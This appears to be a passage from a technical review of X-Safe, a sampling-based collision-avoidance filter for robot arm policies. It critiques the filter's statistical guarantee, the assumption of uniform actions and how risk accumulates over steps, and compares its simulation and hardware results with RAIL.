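The exact set of collision-free joint movements for a robot arm in a cluttered space is usually too complicated to compute, so *X-Safe*, developed at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates it by sampling. *X-Safe* restricts an already trained policy with a ray mask rather than truncation, but a truncated policy could use the same estimated sets.

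In each step, X-Safe starts with a box of small joint movements around the arm's current position. It draws movements uniformly from the box, adds more around the current and proposed positions, and tests each for collisions in a simulator. If too many collide, it searches along a line from each colliding point back towards the arm's intended path, finds the last collision-free point, and cuts off everything beyond it with a flat face. It then samples again from the smaller polytope, for up to 12 rounds.

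If a polytope passes the statistical test, the ray mask shortens the proposed movement to fit inside it. The mask shrinks actions towards the arm's current position rather than the polytope's centre, so the arm stops only if the policy proposes to stop. If no polytope passes in time, a fallback moves the arm towards the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the last polytope tested. The formal guarantee doesn't cover this movement, because that polytope failed the test.

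Under the guarantee, the probability that more than 2% of a polytope's volume is unsafe should be at most 0.5% with the chosen settings. The paper's formula requires at least 2,119 samples for this, but the table of settings lists 1,024. With 1,024 samples, the formula's upper bound on that probability rises to about 8%.

The unsafe share of the volume equals the probability of an unsafe action only if the controller picks its actions uniformly. Suppose the program certifies the cart's accelerations from −1 to −0.49, although the true limit is −0.5. Just under 2% of the interval is then unsafe, so the interval satisfies the condition. The probability of an unsafe action depends on the policy:

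| Policy on the interval from −1 to −0.49 | Probability of an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 2% |
| Truncated Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Truncated Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 0.05 | 86% |
| Mode of either Gaussian | 100% |

The problem gets worse with more joints. Each joint can turn in two directions, so in a box of movements for seven joints, the movements that share one combination of directions fill only 1/128 of the volume, or about 0.8%. All of these movements could be unsafe without breaking the 2% limit, and a policy that reaches towards an obstacle may choose almost nothing else.

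*X-Safe* defends its assumption of uniform actions by arguing that the controller takes only one action from each polytope and that the collision rate in the experiments was below 2%. Taking only one action doesn't help if that action is likely to be in the unsafe part. The extra samples around the proposed movement help because they test the region where the arm is about to go. A simpler safeguard would be to run the collision test on the final, masked movement, which takes only one more simulator call.

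Small probabilities also add up over a run. Goodall and Belardinelli give each step a tolerance and prove that the total risk is at most the sum of these tolerances. Keeping the risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, for example, allows each step only 0.001%. X-Safe's bound of 0.5% per polytope reaches 100% after 200 steps, so it gives no useful limit on the risk over an episode of about 1,000 steps.

A policy learned from safe data offers even less assurance. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) fits a policy to recordings that contain no unsafe states and uses it to keep later learning close to safe behaviour. Lim, Jeong and Lee acknowledge that the fitted policy can still give unsafe behaviour some probability. One of their versions uses a squashed Gaussian, which gives every action between the motor's limits a positive density.

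### X-Safe and RAIL in simulation

*X-Safe* compared its method with RAIL on a task in which a simulated Franka arm picks a can out of a cluttered bin and drops it into another. Both methods protected the same trained policy. The table gives average results, with collisions and interventions as shares of all time steps.

| | Success | Collisions | Interventions | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
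| Unprotected policy | 73.3% | 31.3% | none | 911 |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 22.5% | 1,245 |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 54.2% | 1,057 |

The paper's text gives X-Safe's collision rate as 0.02% instead of the table's 0.04%, and may have mistakenly used the standard error, which is 0.02. Either rate is far below 2%, but most time steps pose little danger, so this doesn't show that the guarantee holds close to obstacles. At 0.04%, the 200 episodes would contain about 85 colliding steps, but the paper doesn't report how many episodes had collisions.

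X-Safe intervenes more often than RAIL because its mask also shortens safe movements when there is little free space ahead, which slows the arm as it approaches an obstacle. RAIL intervenes only if it can't verify the proposed sequence, and then the backup takes over completely.

X-Safe used its fallback in only 4% of time steps, but replacing it with one that simply stopped the arm reduced success from 66% to 44%. The arm got stuck near obstacles because stopping, though safe, left it in the same position, where the policy kept proposing movements that the system couldn't approve.

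Jung and colleagues had measured no collisions for RAIL on their version of this task. *X-Safe* doesn't explain why its rerun found 0.8%. The two papers may count contacts differently, or one of RAIL's assumptions may not have held. For instance, RAIL takes the highest acceleration of each joint from the demonstrations and adds a small margin, so an arm that accelerates faster than that could leave the space the program checked.

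The success rates also overstate how much protection reduces performance, because they include episodes in which the unprotected policy succeeded but hit something. Jung and colleagues separately counted successful episodes without any violation. RAIL lowered their policy's overall success from 78% to 68% but raised its safe success from 58% to 68%. Across four groups of eight policies each, however, the average change in safe success ranged from a loss of 7.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.3.

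### Evidence from hardware

*X-Safe* also tested a UFactory xArm7, a physical seven-joint arm, on picking up an object and placing it in a bin. The policy took camera images as input and had learned from 100 obstacle-free demonstrations. The researchers then put a cylinder in the arm's usual path and ran each setting 25 times.

| Setting | Success | Runs with a collision | Average time of successful runs |
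|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 64% | not applicable | 49 s |
| Obstacle, unprotected | 52% | 100% | 54 s |
| Obstacle, X-Safe | 44% | 0% | 97 s |

The difference in collisions is too large to be chance, but the last two rows differ by only two successful runs. Zero collisions in 25 runs still allows a true collision rate of up to 11% per run at 95% confidence. There were also no collisions in 20 further runs in which the system estimated the cylinder's position from a camera and enlarged the cylinder by 2 mm to cover the calibration error.

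X-Safe intervened in 71% of the time steps of successful runs. The remaining failures came from a loop in which the fallback moved the arm away from the obstacle and the policy moved it back. On hardware, the system also switched to the fallback whenever a movement came too close to the edge of the polytope, even if the polytope had passed its test. The collision-free runs are therefore evidence for the sampling guarantee combined with this extra margin, not for the guarantee alone.

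In another test, a person tried to steer the arm into obstacles, and the fallback moved it away each time. This tests the uniform-action assumption better than a cooperative policy would, but the paper doesn't report the number of attempts. Jung and colleagues tested RAIL on a physical Franka arm that had to move an object among wine glasses. The protected policy completed the task safely and the unprotected one violated the limits, but they don't report the number of runs either. Each plan took 0.42 s, and the system treated the obstacles as stationary.

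Neither arm used a truncated policy. No hardware test of a Gaussian policy truncated to a state-dependent safe set appears to have been published in robotics or power systems. Stolz and colleagues' benchmarks and the highway study by De Cooman and colleagues were simulations. In *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025), truncated Gaussians trained more stably than squashed ones on four simulated tasks with a dog or a humanoid, but the limits were fixed.

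The survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists physical experiments for replacement and projection, including one with a small race car, but none for action masking. It was written before continuous truncation was common. All six power-system studies it covers used simulators.

*Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) may be an exception, because it cites a reference work on the truncated normal distribution. But programmers also use truncated normals to initialize network weights, so the citation doesn't establish that the car sampled its commands from one.
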